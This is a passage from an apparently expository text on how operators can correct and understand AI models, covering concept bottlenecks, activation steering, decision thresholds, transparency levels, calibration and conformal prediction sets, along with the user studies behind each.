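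In mathematical terms, the developer splits the model in two. A hook network computes *p*(*z* | *x*), the probability of each value of the hook *z* given the input *x*. A prediction network computes *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), the probability of the output *y* given the input and a particular value of the hook. The whole model's prediction is the average over all the values of the hook, weighted by their probabilities:

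*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*).

Suppose that the pump model has a hook for the cause of the vibration, with the values A (worn bearing) and B (loose sensor), and that *y* is a failure within ten days. From tonight's readings, the hook network computes a probability of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The prediction network computes a failure probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B. Then

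*p*(*y*) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This calculation, from the input through the hook to the output, is forward inference. If the operator checks the sensor, finds it loose and sets the hook to B, the failure probability falls to 0.2, because a pump with a loose sensor can still fail. An operator who is 60% sure that the sensor is loose could enter that figure, which gives a failure probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the interface offers only A or B, they must either claim more certainty than they have or leave the hook alone.

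Backward inference goes from an output to the hook value that best accounts for it. If the pump does fail within ten days, the probability that the bearing was worn rises to

*p*(A | *y*) = 0.63 / 0.69 = 0.91.

If ten days pass without a failure, it drops to 0.07 / 0.31, or 0.23. An operator can also run the calculation in advance by assuming an outcome and checking which cause the model would assign to it. If the operator expects a blocked inlet to make the pump fail, but the hook has no value for that cause, they learn that the model can't represent their reason.

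### The summarisation tool

Gehrmann and colleagues built a hook into a tool for summarising news articles. The tool's model can write a new word or copy one from the article. Each word in the article has a tag of 1 or 0, and the model may copy only words tagged 1. The hook network estimates which words are important enough to copy. When the user deselects a sentence, the software tags all its words 0.

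In a scripted example of how the tool works, a user called Anna wants to summarise an article about water on Mars. She selects the whole article and requests three sentences, and red underlines show which parts of the article they cover. She asks for a fourth sentence from the same parts but dislikes the result, so she deletes it, deselects the passage that influenced it most and requests another. She then types "the water is", lets the model complete the sentence and changes a verb to the past tense. The underlines update to match her edit. Finally, she selects a passage that has no underlines yet and has the model summarise it. Anna uses the hook, fixed opening words and edits to the finished text on one screen, and each lets her do something the others don't.

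The underlines come from backward inference, which runs automatically after each edit because it can't overwrite anything. Forward inference can change the summary, so it runs only when the user presses a button. This is a good rule for other interfaces too, since people need to know which actions will alter work they have already accepted.

Deselecting a sentence in the tool prevents the model from copying its words, but the model can still write new ones, so a topic the user meant to exclude may reappear in a paraphrase. The underlines come from a separate network that estimates which words in the article a summary drew on, so they aren't a record of what the summariser did. Using a separate network does allow the tool to analyse sentences that the user wrote. The team's first version of this network was accurate by the usual measures but revealed nothing useful in the interface, so they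 had to train a better one.

The evidence for the tool is also thin. Anna is fictional, and the team ran only internal tests, which led them to combine several views into one. The team also found that users had more control when they built up a summary from a short draft. No user study measured whether people wrote better or faster summaries with the hook. Gehrmann and colleagues report that the hook improved the model's fully automatic summaries, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether giving users control is valuable.

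They used a single hook because each additional one makes training harder, may reduce accuracy and gives the user more to deal with. Even a hook with two values can be worthwhile. For example, they describe gender as a hook in Google Translate. When the source language leaves gender open, as Turkish often does, Google Translate shows both translations and the user picks one. An agent's plan can also serve as a hook, though editing it raises other problems.

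### Correcting a named concept

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models that first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the input *x* into concepts and *f* turns the concepts into an answer. For a knee X-ray, *g* might predict a narrow joint space and a bone spur, and *f* would compute the severity of arthritis from them. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change that concept to "absent", and the model recomputes the severity.

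To build such a model, the developer resizes one layer of a neural network so that it contains one number per concept, then trains the network on examples that people have labelled with both concepts and answers. The labelling takes the most work. Koh and colleagues used 10 clinical concepts for knee X-rays and 112 visual attributes, such as wing colour, to tell apart 200 species of bird. The bottleneck reduced accuracy little, if at all. For knees, the typical error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was 0.42 with the best bottleneck models and 0.44 with a standard model. For birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs and the standard model 17.5%.

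Koh and colleagues then simulated corrections with a program that replaced predicted concepts with their labelled values. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But the benefit depended on how they had trained the model. When they trained *f* on the true concept values, it gained most from a full set of corrections but did slightly worse without any. When they trained both parts together and gave the concepts too little weight, correcting the concepts made the answers slightly worse. The model's concept values no longer matched their names, so the control labelled "bone spur" no longer set the model's value for bone spurs. Designers therefore need to test the effect of corrections directly, because good accuracy on concepts and answers doesn't guarantee that corrections will help.

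If the concepts don't cover everything relevant, a developer may let the model bypass the bottleneck and use the raw image as well. The operator's correction then affects the answer less, since the image may still contain the information they tried to correct. Operators also need to understand that they are changing a value in the model, not a fact about the patient. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value would then improve the prediction, but that wouldn't show that reducing the swelling treats the disease.

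Several later papers also simulate the person. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program boosted the concepts that the labels listed as present in each image. This corrected 41.08% of the model's wrong predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but made 2.67% of the correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the intermediate quantity is a written description of the image, which a person can edit. The "human intervention" in its experiment added a concept typical of the correct class, which an operator couldn't choose without already knowing the answer. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the model confused most. In some of the *Chat-CBM* (2025) experiments, another language model made the edits. These results show that the models respond to good corrections,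 but they don't show whether people make good corrections.

### When people make the corrections

Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions in ten images each. The model was right on 70% of these images, and participants could adjust its 22 concepts with sliders. Seven did so, making 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments often brought the concepts closer to dermatologists' labels, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

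The likely explanation is that the model weighted the concepts differently than the experts would have. A doctor may correctly mark a lesion as having "scale" and see no change, because that concept barely affects the model's prediction. The interface could avoid some of this wasted effort by showing how much each concept would move the prediction before the doctor edits any of them.

When the experts made adjustments, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they made none. Furby and colleagues interpret this to mean that the sliders helped people match their trust to the model's true accuracy. But the experts may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model, and the study had too few participants to determine which explanation is right.

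In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Some could adjust the model's concepts. With a less accurate model, those who did so chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. Across both models, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Corrections seem to help more when the model is less accurate.

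Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Another told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Everyone judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of support, which produced the following accuracies:

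| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts added at most one percentage point over only showing them. With the emails, seeing the concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. There were only two possible answers, so people's accuracy on the items the model got wrong is the rate at which they caught its mistakes. This catch rate was 55% for people who saw only the model's answer and 68% for those who also saw concepts they couldn't change.

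About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy in that group rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the answer. The remaining participants had a catch rate of 65% and a false-override rate of 9%. However, the researchers didn't exclude the least engaged people from the comparison group, so part of the difference may reflect effort. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails, so effort probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It is still safer to compare the full groups, whose accuracies of 83% and 79% weren't significantly different.

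In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 concept predictions, 100 of them wrong, and that people change concepts at these rates and keep every change. They would fix 33 errors and introduce 45. At these rates, corrections improve accuracy only if the model gets more than about 13% of the concepts wrong. For the emails, where people changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, the threshold is about 29%. Some changes were probably experiments that people later undid, so this calculation overstates the harm. Even so, an interface that invites people to correct an accurate model has to help them find the few errors.

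Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept corrections are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actually use the controls. "Striped chest", for example, is easier to recognise than "time pressure". They also criticise the sliders in the blackjack experiment, because a halfway value is hard to interpret when a concept must be either present or absent. Operators still need a way to express uncertainty, but a labelled choice such as "probably absent" would be clearer, provided the model treats it as a probability.

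### Steering internal activations

Concept bottlenecks require labelled concepts before training. Activation steering instead adjusts a model that already exists. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as recommending luxury or budget restaurants, and find a direction *v* that separates the two groups. During inference, the software shifts the activations *h* along that direction by an amount *N*:

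*h* ← *h* + *Nv*.

A positive *N* strengthens the property and a negative one weakens or reverses it, so designers can connect *N* to a slider. The model's weights don't change, but the software needs access to the activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't provide that access.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this method to show people what a chatbot, Meta's open model LLaMa2Chat-13B, had inferred about them. The team used 13,900 artificial conversations to train probes, simple classifiers that estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations not used in training. A dashboard beside the chat displays the estimates with a confidence percentage. Users can pin an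 attribute, for instance by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot answers again.

To set the attributes, the team trained a second group of probes on a different part of the conversation. They then asked the model questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly identified the attribute they had set from the answers in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 80% to 93% for the original probes. So the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing it, and a designer has to test a control separately from the display.

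Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the system to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants were more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot, and five spontaneously compared its controls with prompting and preferred their simplicity. Nearly half of the participants used the dashboard to find biased answers. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. Five people found it uncomfortable to see what the system had inferred about them. Participants valued the controls and learned from them, but the study didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

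The controls also had unintended effects. When the team set the socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. When a participant made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A user may reasonably expect this setting to produce cheaper suggestions, but not false information about flights.

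It is also uncertain what such a display measures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little unless it is compared with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve on their own, and a ceiling, the best score possible with all the available information. If a probe scores 0.96, the floor is 0.90 and the ceiling is 1.00, the probe has achieved only 60% of the possible improvement over those simple features. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and found that the text itself largely explains some of their claims. A dashboard might therefore be detecting wording typical of teenagers, whether or not the model uses the writer's age. The steering test by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence of such use than the probes' accuracy, because changing the activations changed the model's answers.

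Later work has concentrated on how people should operate the control. Bo and colleagues steered five open models towards preferences such as luxury or budget restaurants and built three interfaces. In the first, the user moves a slider during the conversation. In the second, the user chooses between sample answers beforehand, and the system infers the setting from those choices. In the third, the system adjusts the setting in the background according to the user's replies. The researchers adjusted one preference at a time because too much steering makes a model unstable. In a study with 14 people, steering showed potential to match participants' preferences better than prompting alone, but participants disagreed about how much control and transparency they wanted. The background method requires the least effort, but it suits a restaurant guide better than a control room, where operators must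 know which of their remarks changed the model's behaviour.

Developers also have to decide which sliders to offer. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that identifies stylistic dimensions automatically, so users can find options they might not have thought to request. Its study with 16 participants compared sliders with ordinary prompting on the same model, so a difference between models could not be mistaken for a benefit of the interface.

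The side effects in the dashboard show why a slider needs its own tests. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) proposes evaluating internal controls on six properties, including dose response, reversal and the preservation of unrelated behaviour. For a budget slider, a tester could check that moving it further makes the suggestions steadily cheaper, that moving it the other way makes them more expensive, and that the opening hours stay the same, a test the Hawaii answer would fail.

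### Decision thresholds and finished outputs

Many models produce a probability, and a threshold turns it into an action. If a plant issues warnings when the probability of failure is 50% or more, a pump at 40% won't trigger a warning unless an operator lowers the threshold to 40% or less. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model's computation, so the developer only has to make the probability and the threshold accessible.

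The costs of the two kinds of error determine where the threshold should be. If a missed failure costs *M* and a needless inspection costs *N*, a warning is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*, which means when

*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a missed failure costs fifty times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold for inspection is 1/51, or about 2%. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If pumps that the model rates at 2% fail 10% of the time, the plant's threshold will be wrong.

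Changing the warning threshold is a poor way to correct a single case. Raising it to silence warnings about pump 3 also suppresses genuine warnings about other pumps, unless the software limits the change to that pump and that night. Lowering it catches more failures but also produces more false warnings, which can make the operator less attentive. Adjusting the threshold suits an operator who disagrees with the plant's balance between missed failures and false warnings, rather than one who knows something about a particular sensor.

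The last place to intervene is the finished output, which the operator can reject, replace or edit. This works with any model, including one that runs on another company's servers, and the operator knows exactly what the result will be. An operator can reject a warning in a second, but rewriting a bad report can take longer than writing a new one.

The weakness of output edits is that they don't feed back into the model's computation. If the operator moves the repair of pump 3 to Friday, the spare-parts order the model prepared for Wednesday doesn't change. Designers can have the software recompute everything that depended on the edited value, or at least flag it as out of date. Gehrmann and colleagues similarly point out that users of ordinary summarisers can't use the model to check their own edits. Backward inference partly solves this by showing which passages of the article the edited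 summary now covers.

### Comparing the entry points

The ratings in this table are judgements about typical cases, and a particular system may do better or worse.

| Entry point | Operator's effort | Precision | Predictability of the effect | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input or instructions | Low for removing a reading; higher for rewording a prompt | Low to medium | Low for prompts; higher for simple data | Usually none, but it must handle edited inputs |
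| Fixed words | Low | High for the fixed words, low for the rest | Medium | None for opening words; sometimes a new model for later ones |
| Clicks and scribbles | Low per click, but they add up | High near the click | Medium, because other parts may move | An extra input and training with clicks |
| Hooks and concepts | Low if the error is easy to find | High if the value matches its name | Medium to high after testing | A redesigned model, often with labelled concepts |
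| Internal activations | Very low | Low to medium | Low, with possible side effects | No retraining, but access to internals |
| Decision threshold | Very low | Low for a single case | High for the rule, lower for the number of warnings | None, but it needs calibrated confidence |
| Finished output | Very low for rejecting, high for rewriting | Complete for the edited part | High | None |

What the operator knows is the best guide to where their input should enter the model's computation. An operator who knows that a reading is wrong should be able to remove it, and one who knows the cause of the vibration should be able to set the cause. A hook is worth the expense when the same kind of correction comes up often, operators can recognise the error reliably, and the correction should change several outputs at once. If operators correct the cause of a vibration only twice a year, rejecting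 the warning and entering a new repair date by hand will cost the plant far less than a new model. The plant needs the reject button in any case, because an operator may have good evidence that the model cannot represent, such as a smell of burning near the pump.

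## Showing what the model is doing within the work

An operator who can mark a sensor as faulty won't do so unless the screen shows that a warning depends on it. But every extra item on the screen takes time to read, and some make people more willing to accept a wrong output. Designers therefore have to choose each item for the decision it supports and put it where the operator can check it.

### Three levels of information

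In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model for deciding what an automated system should show the person working with it. The model has three levels, which correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

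The table assigns seven kinds of information to these levels. Some assignments are a matter of judgement, because the model doesn't list evidence or alternatives separately.

| Information | Level | Example at pump 3 | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | 1 | The changeover to the standby pump starts in ten minutes | Whether to let it go ahead |
| Reasons | 2 | The vibration reading contributed most to the warning | Whether the model has misread or overlooked something |
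| Evidence | 2 | The vibration curve, with the sensor's installation date | Whether the reason holds up |
| Known limits | 2 | The training data contained no electrical faults | Whether to rely on the model for this case |
| Predicted outcome | 3 | Failure within ten days | How soon to act |
| Confidence | 3 | A probability of 80% | Whether to act now or investigate first |
| Alternatives | 3 | A loose sensor could also explain the readings | What else to check |

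A reason, which describes the model's computation, is easy to confuse with evidence, which the operator can examine. For example, "the vibration is abnormal" is only a reason unless the operator can also see the vibration curve.

Several experiments have varied the level of information. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had people command unmanned vehicles with a software planner that recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions with Level 1 information, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the planner's advice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. The pump operator is in a similar position when they know about a new sensor that the model has no information about.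 Participants were best at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when they had all three levels, and they took no longer to respond.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty added separately. Participants again performed best when the display showed everything, but this time the extra information slowed them down. Selkowitz and colleagues tested similar displays for a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Adding predictions helped people understand the robot's reasoning and anticipate its behaviour, but adding uncertainty gave no further benefit, possibly because participants were monitoring the robot rather than choosing between plans, so the uncertainty had little relevance to their decisions.

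More detail can also make performance worse. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants received only the recommendation, some also received a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and some received both the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When people knew nothing about the new route, the reason alone made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the time cancelled the benefit, perhaps because "1 hour" is ambiguous. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons gave no clear benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency.

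In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants reported more trust in the two conditions where they performed worse, so a designer who judged the displays by a trust questionnaire would have chosen the wrong one. The wording of an explanation may matter too. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. At the plant, "vibration has doubled since 14:00" would be a descriptive explanation and "start the standby pump" a prescriptive one.

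### Marks on the work and panels beside it

If a model outlines the region of a chest X-ray that it responded to, the radiologist can look there and decide whether it shows a tumour or an overlapping rib. If a panel beside the image showed only the word "abnormal", the radiologist would have to search the whole image. Designers can also draw a proposed route on the map, or highlight the clause in a contract that supports a summary. In an experiment on product reviews, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, highlighted words within the review so that readers didn't have to go back and forth between the text and an explanation.

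Direct evidence about where to place information is limited. Mercado and colleagues put much of their information on the map, while Stowers and colleagues moved it to a separate area below. Only the second group found that more information slowed people down. But the experiments also differed in the information they showed, so the layout may not have caused the delay.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of marking the image. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, called for a follow-up CT scan. They read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Each result appeared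 as "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image, and in the last session a box also marked the suspicious region on images labelled "Abnormal".

The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file. They left one radiologist out of the analysis for not fully believing the cover story. The other five made the following errors on the 12 images with wrong results:

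| Condition | Missed cancers when the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Needless follow-ups when it was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results misled the radiologists in every AI condition. They missed fewer cancers with the box than with a kept result and no box. They also recommended fewer needless follow-ups, but that drop could have been due to chance. The drop in missed cancers is puzzling because the four cancers the AI missed had no box, since it had labelled those images "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists with more attention for these. Practice could also explain it, because the session with the box always came last, after the radiologists had read the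 images three times. Five radiologists read the four images, giving only 20 readings per condition, so the difference between missing 33.0% and 20.7% of cancers amounts to two or three readings.

The radiologists ordered fewer needless follow-ups when they believed the AI result would be deleted than when they believed it would be kept. They also missed fewer cancers, but not significantly fewer. The researchers think disagreeing with the AI feels riskier when the disagreement is recorded. A plant can't delete its model's warnings, because it needs them to investigate incidents. But it can store the operator's reason for rejecting a warning with the warning itself, so that anyone who reads the record later sees both.

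### SMILY

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, often compare a difficult sample with images from earlier patients. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents a search tool built for this, called SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours"). The pathologist submits an image, and SMILY shows about 15 similar ones with their diagnoses, which the pathologist can use as evidence in making their own diagnosis.

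What counts as similar depends on the case. A pathologist may care about the shape of the glands at one moment and want to ignore inflammation at another. SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, so that images that look alike have similar numbers. It then finds the images whose embeddings are closest to that of the pathologist's image, the query. Three tools change the query:

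- **Refine by region.** The pathologist crops the part that matters, and SMILY searches for images similar to the crop. If the crop is a shape the model can't use, a red outline marks the area it will use instead.
- **Refine by example.** The pathologist picks useful results, and SMILY searches with the average of their embeddings.
- **Refine by concept.** The pathologist moves a slider to see more or less of a feature such as fused glands.

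The sliders use the same arithmetic as activation steering. Moving one by 0.5 changes the query *q* to *q* + 0.5*v*, where *v* is the direction for that feature. This changes which past cases appear, but it doesn't alter the network or the patient's image. A slider can still bring up irrelevant cases. At its maximum, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned benign tissue with small dots that resembled fused glands.

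Cai and colleagues first checked whether the tools worked as intended. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from which search rated how strongly the desired feature appeared, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with the region tool, from 2.8 to 4.6 with the example tool and from 2.6 to 5.4 with the concept tool.

Twelve pathologists then each assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated SMILY's results as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), and they rated the system as less effort to use (2.8 against 3.3) and more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Diagnostic accuracy and the pathologists' confidence did not differ significantly, though the study was too small to detect subtle differences. So the pathologists trusted SMILY more, but the study doesn't show that this trust was deserved.

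They also used the tools in ways that a fixed list of results wouldn't have allowed. Some moved the slider for fused glands back and forth to see where their sample lay between two grades of cancer. Others used the tools to work out whether a strange result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. Varying the evidence let them test ideas, so a display for a difficult judgement may need its own controls.

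### Calibrated confidence

A confidence figure helps the operator decide whether to act on a warning or investigate first, but only if it is calibrated. Suppose the pump model has issued 200 warnings, each giving about an 80% probability of failure within ten days. If 160 of those pumps failed in that time, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 120 failed, the true rate is 60% and the model is overconfident. The plant has to repeat the comparison at other levels, using cases whose outcome it knows.

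Many neural networks produce figures that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. A function called softmax converts the network's final scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this conversion doesn't ensure that the numbers match how often the network is right. Developers can correct the numbers using cases kept out of training. If pumps given an 80% chance of failing fail only 60% of the time, the software can display 60% instead. Developers need to recheck the correction when the plant buys new pumps or changes how it runs them.

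Calibration doesn't guarantee that a figure is useful. If 5% of a plant's pumps fail in any ten-day period, a model that always displays 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish healthy pumps from damaged ones. A calibrated figure is also an average over all the cases that receive it. An operator who knows that pump 3 got a new sensor this afternoon has reason to think an 80% warning for that pump is less reliable than most 80% warnings. The screen should show which readings the figure depends on, so that the operator can tell whether what they know is relevant to it.

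### Prediction sets

A single answer with a confidence figure doesn't show what else might be wrong with the pump. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that includes the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets from any model's scores. A plant that wants 90% coverage could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 past alarms that the model didn't train on and whose true cause is known. These are the calibration cases.
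2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause. A high score means that the model thought the true cause unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With *n* cases and a permitted error rate of *α*, it is the score in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new alarm, calculate 1 minus the probability of every possible cause, and keep each cause whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

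Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8. For tonight's alarm, the model produces these probabilities:

| Possible cause | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Loose sensor | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Damaged diffuser | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| River debris | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The operator sees a set of two causes and knows to check the sensor before ordering a bearing. If the model had given the worn bearing a probability of 0.95, the set would have contained only that cause, so a larger set indicates that the model is less certain.

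The method works because, if tonight's alarm comes from the same process as the 99 past ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the scores. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the true cause at least 90% of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this, although poor ones tend to produce long lists. But the new case and the calibration cases do have to be exchangeable, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. A new type of pump would break this condition.

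The 90% is also an average over many alarms and many possible choices of calibration cases. With only 99 calibration cases, the true coverage will typically be a few percentage points above or below the target. Coverage can also vary widely between groups. If nine out of ten alarms come from old pumps with 95% coverage and the rest come from new pumps with 45%, the overall figure is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as if it applied to an individual case. The label "we are 90% sure it is one of these two" makes this mistake. An accurate label would be "lists like this include the true cause in about 90% of alarms".

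A set also does not show which of its members is more likely. Hullman and colleagues observe that people must then find their own way to choose, whereas they can weigh a calibrated probability directly against the consequences of each decision. If the plant has calibrated probabilities, it can show them beside the causes in the set.

### Trials of prediction sets with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with lists that always contained the model's three most likely answers. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw three answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched how often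 the two kinds of list included the right answer, so that this would not give either kind an advantage.

People shown prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three answers. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and helped most when they contained only one. When the researchers made the emotion sets slightly longer, accuracy dropped to 56.9%. Prediction sets didn't make people consistently faster.

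People with prediction sets did worse than the model alone on the emotion task, where the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. They also did worse than the model on names, but better on photographs. Cresswell and colleagues also found that the model tended to lower people's accuracy on the kinds of object it recognised poorly, such as batteries and bandages. A designer would need to know about such weaknesses before using the sets.

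In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 participants a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. They showed participants no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set. The top answers came with softmax scores, but the sets did not. Each participant labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

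Prediction sets gave no advantage on easy images. On easy degraded images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the model's top answer and 79.5% with a set. Long sets were a particular problem on hard, undegraded images, where accuracy was 74.2% with sets averaging eight labels and 52.8% with sets averaging about 51. The images with longer sets were probably also harder, so length may not account for the whole difference.

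Hard degraded images produced the most revealing results:

| Average set size | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the images in the first row, people did best with a prediction set, even though it averaged 30 labels. On the images in the second row, people did no better with a set of 91 labels than with no help, and the other displays hurt their performance. The top ten answers included the right one for only 20% of these images, and people who relied on them did much worse than people who had no help. The prediction sets included the right answer for 90% of these images, but this was partly luck, because degrading the images broke the condition that the coverage guarantee depends on.

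The two studies agree that short lists help more than long ones. A designer could set a maximum length based on how many causes an operator has time to check. If a list would exceed it, the screen could instead show the sensor curves with a message that the model can't narrow down the cause. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that withholding predictions may be better for some hard and unfamiliar images.

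### The dispute over explanations

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when one makes no sense and reject the output. In earlier studies, people with explanations did better than people working alone, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study on detecting fake reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with AI and explanations, while the AI was 87.0% accurate by itself. The explanations may have helped people only by persuading them to follow the more accurate AI.

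They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In a pilot study, three groups of 50 people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. One group saw the model's answer and confidence. Another also saw the words that counted most towards that answer, and the third saw words for both possible answers. Highlighting words for the model's answer slightly improved people's accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. Highlighting words for both answers weakened this effect, probably because it drew attention to evidence against the model's answer.

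The main study used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI. People who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence figure did better than people or the AI did alone. Adding explanations didn't increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

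*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier studies found no reduction in overreliance because of the tasks they chose. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. Reading a short review, for example, takes hardly longer than studying the words highlighted in it as an explanation. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

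Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong 5% of the time and each error the operator accepts adds 20 minutes to their work. A check that would catch every error saves one minute per case on average, so it's worth making if it takes 30 seconds but not if it takes three minutes. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the average saving falls to 12 seconds, and even the 30-second check takes longer than it saves. The plant may lose far more from an error than the operator does, so operators who check only when it saves them time may still check too little for the plant.

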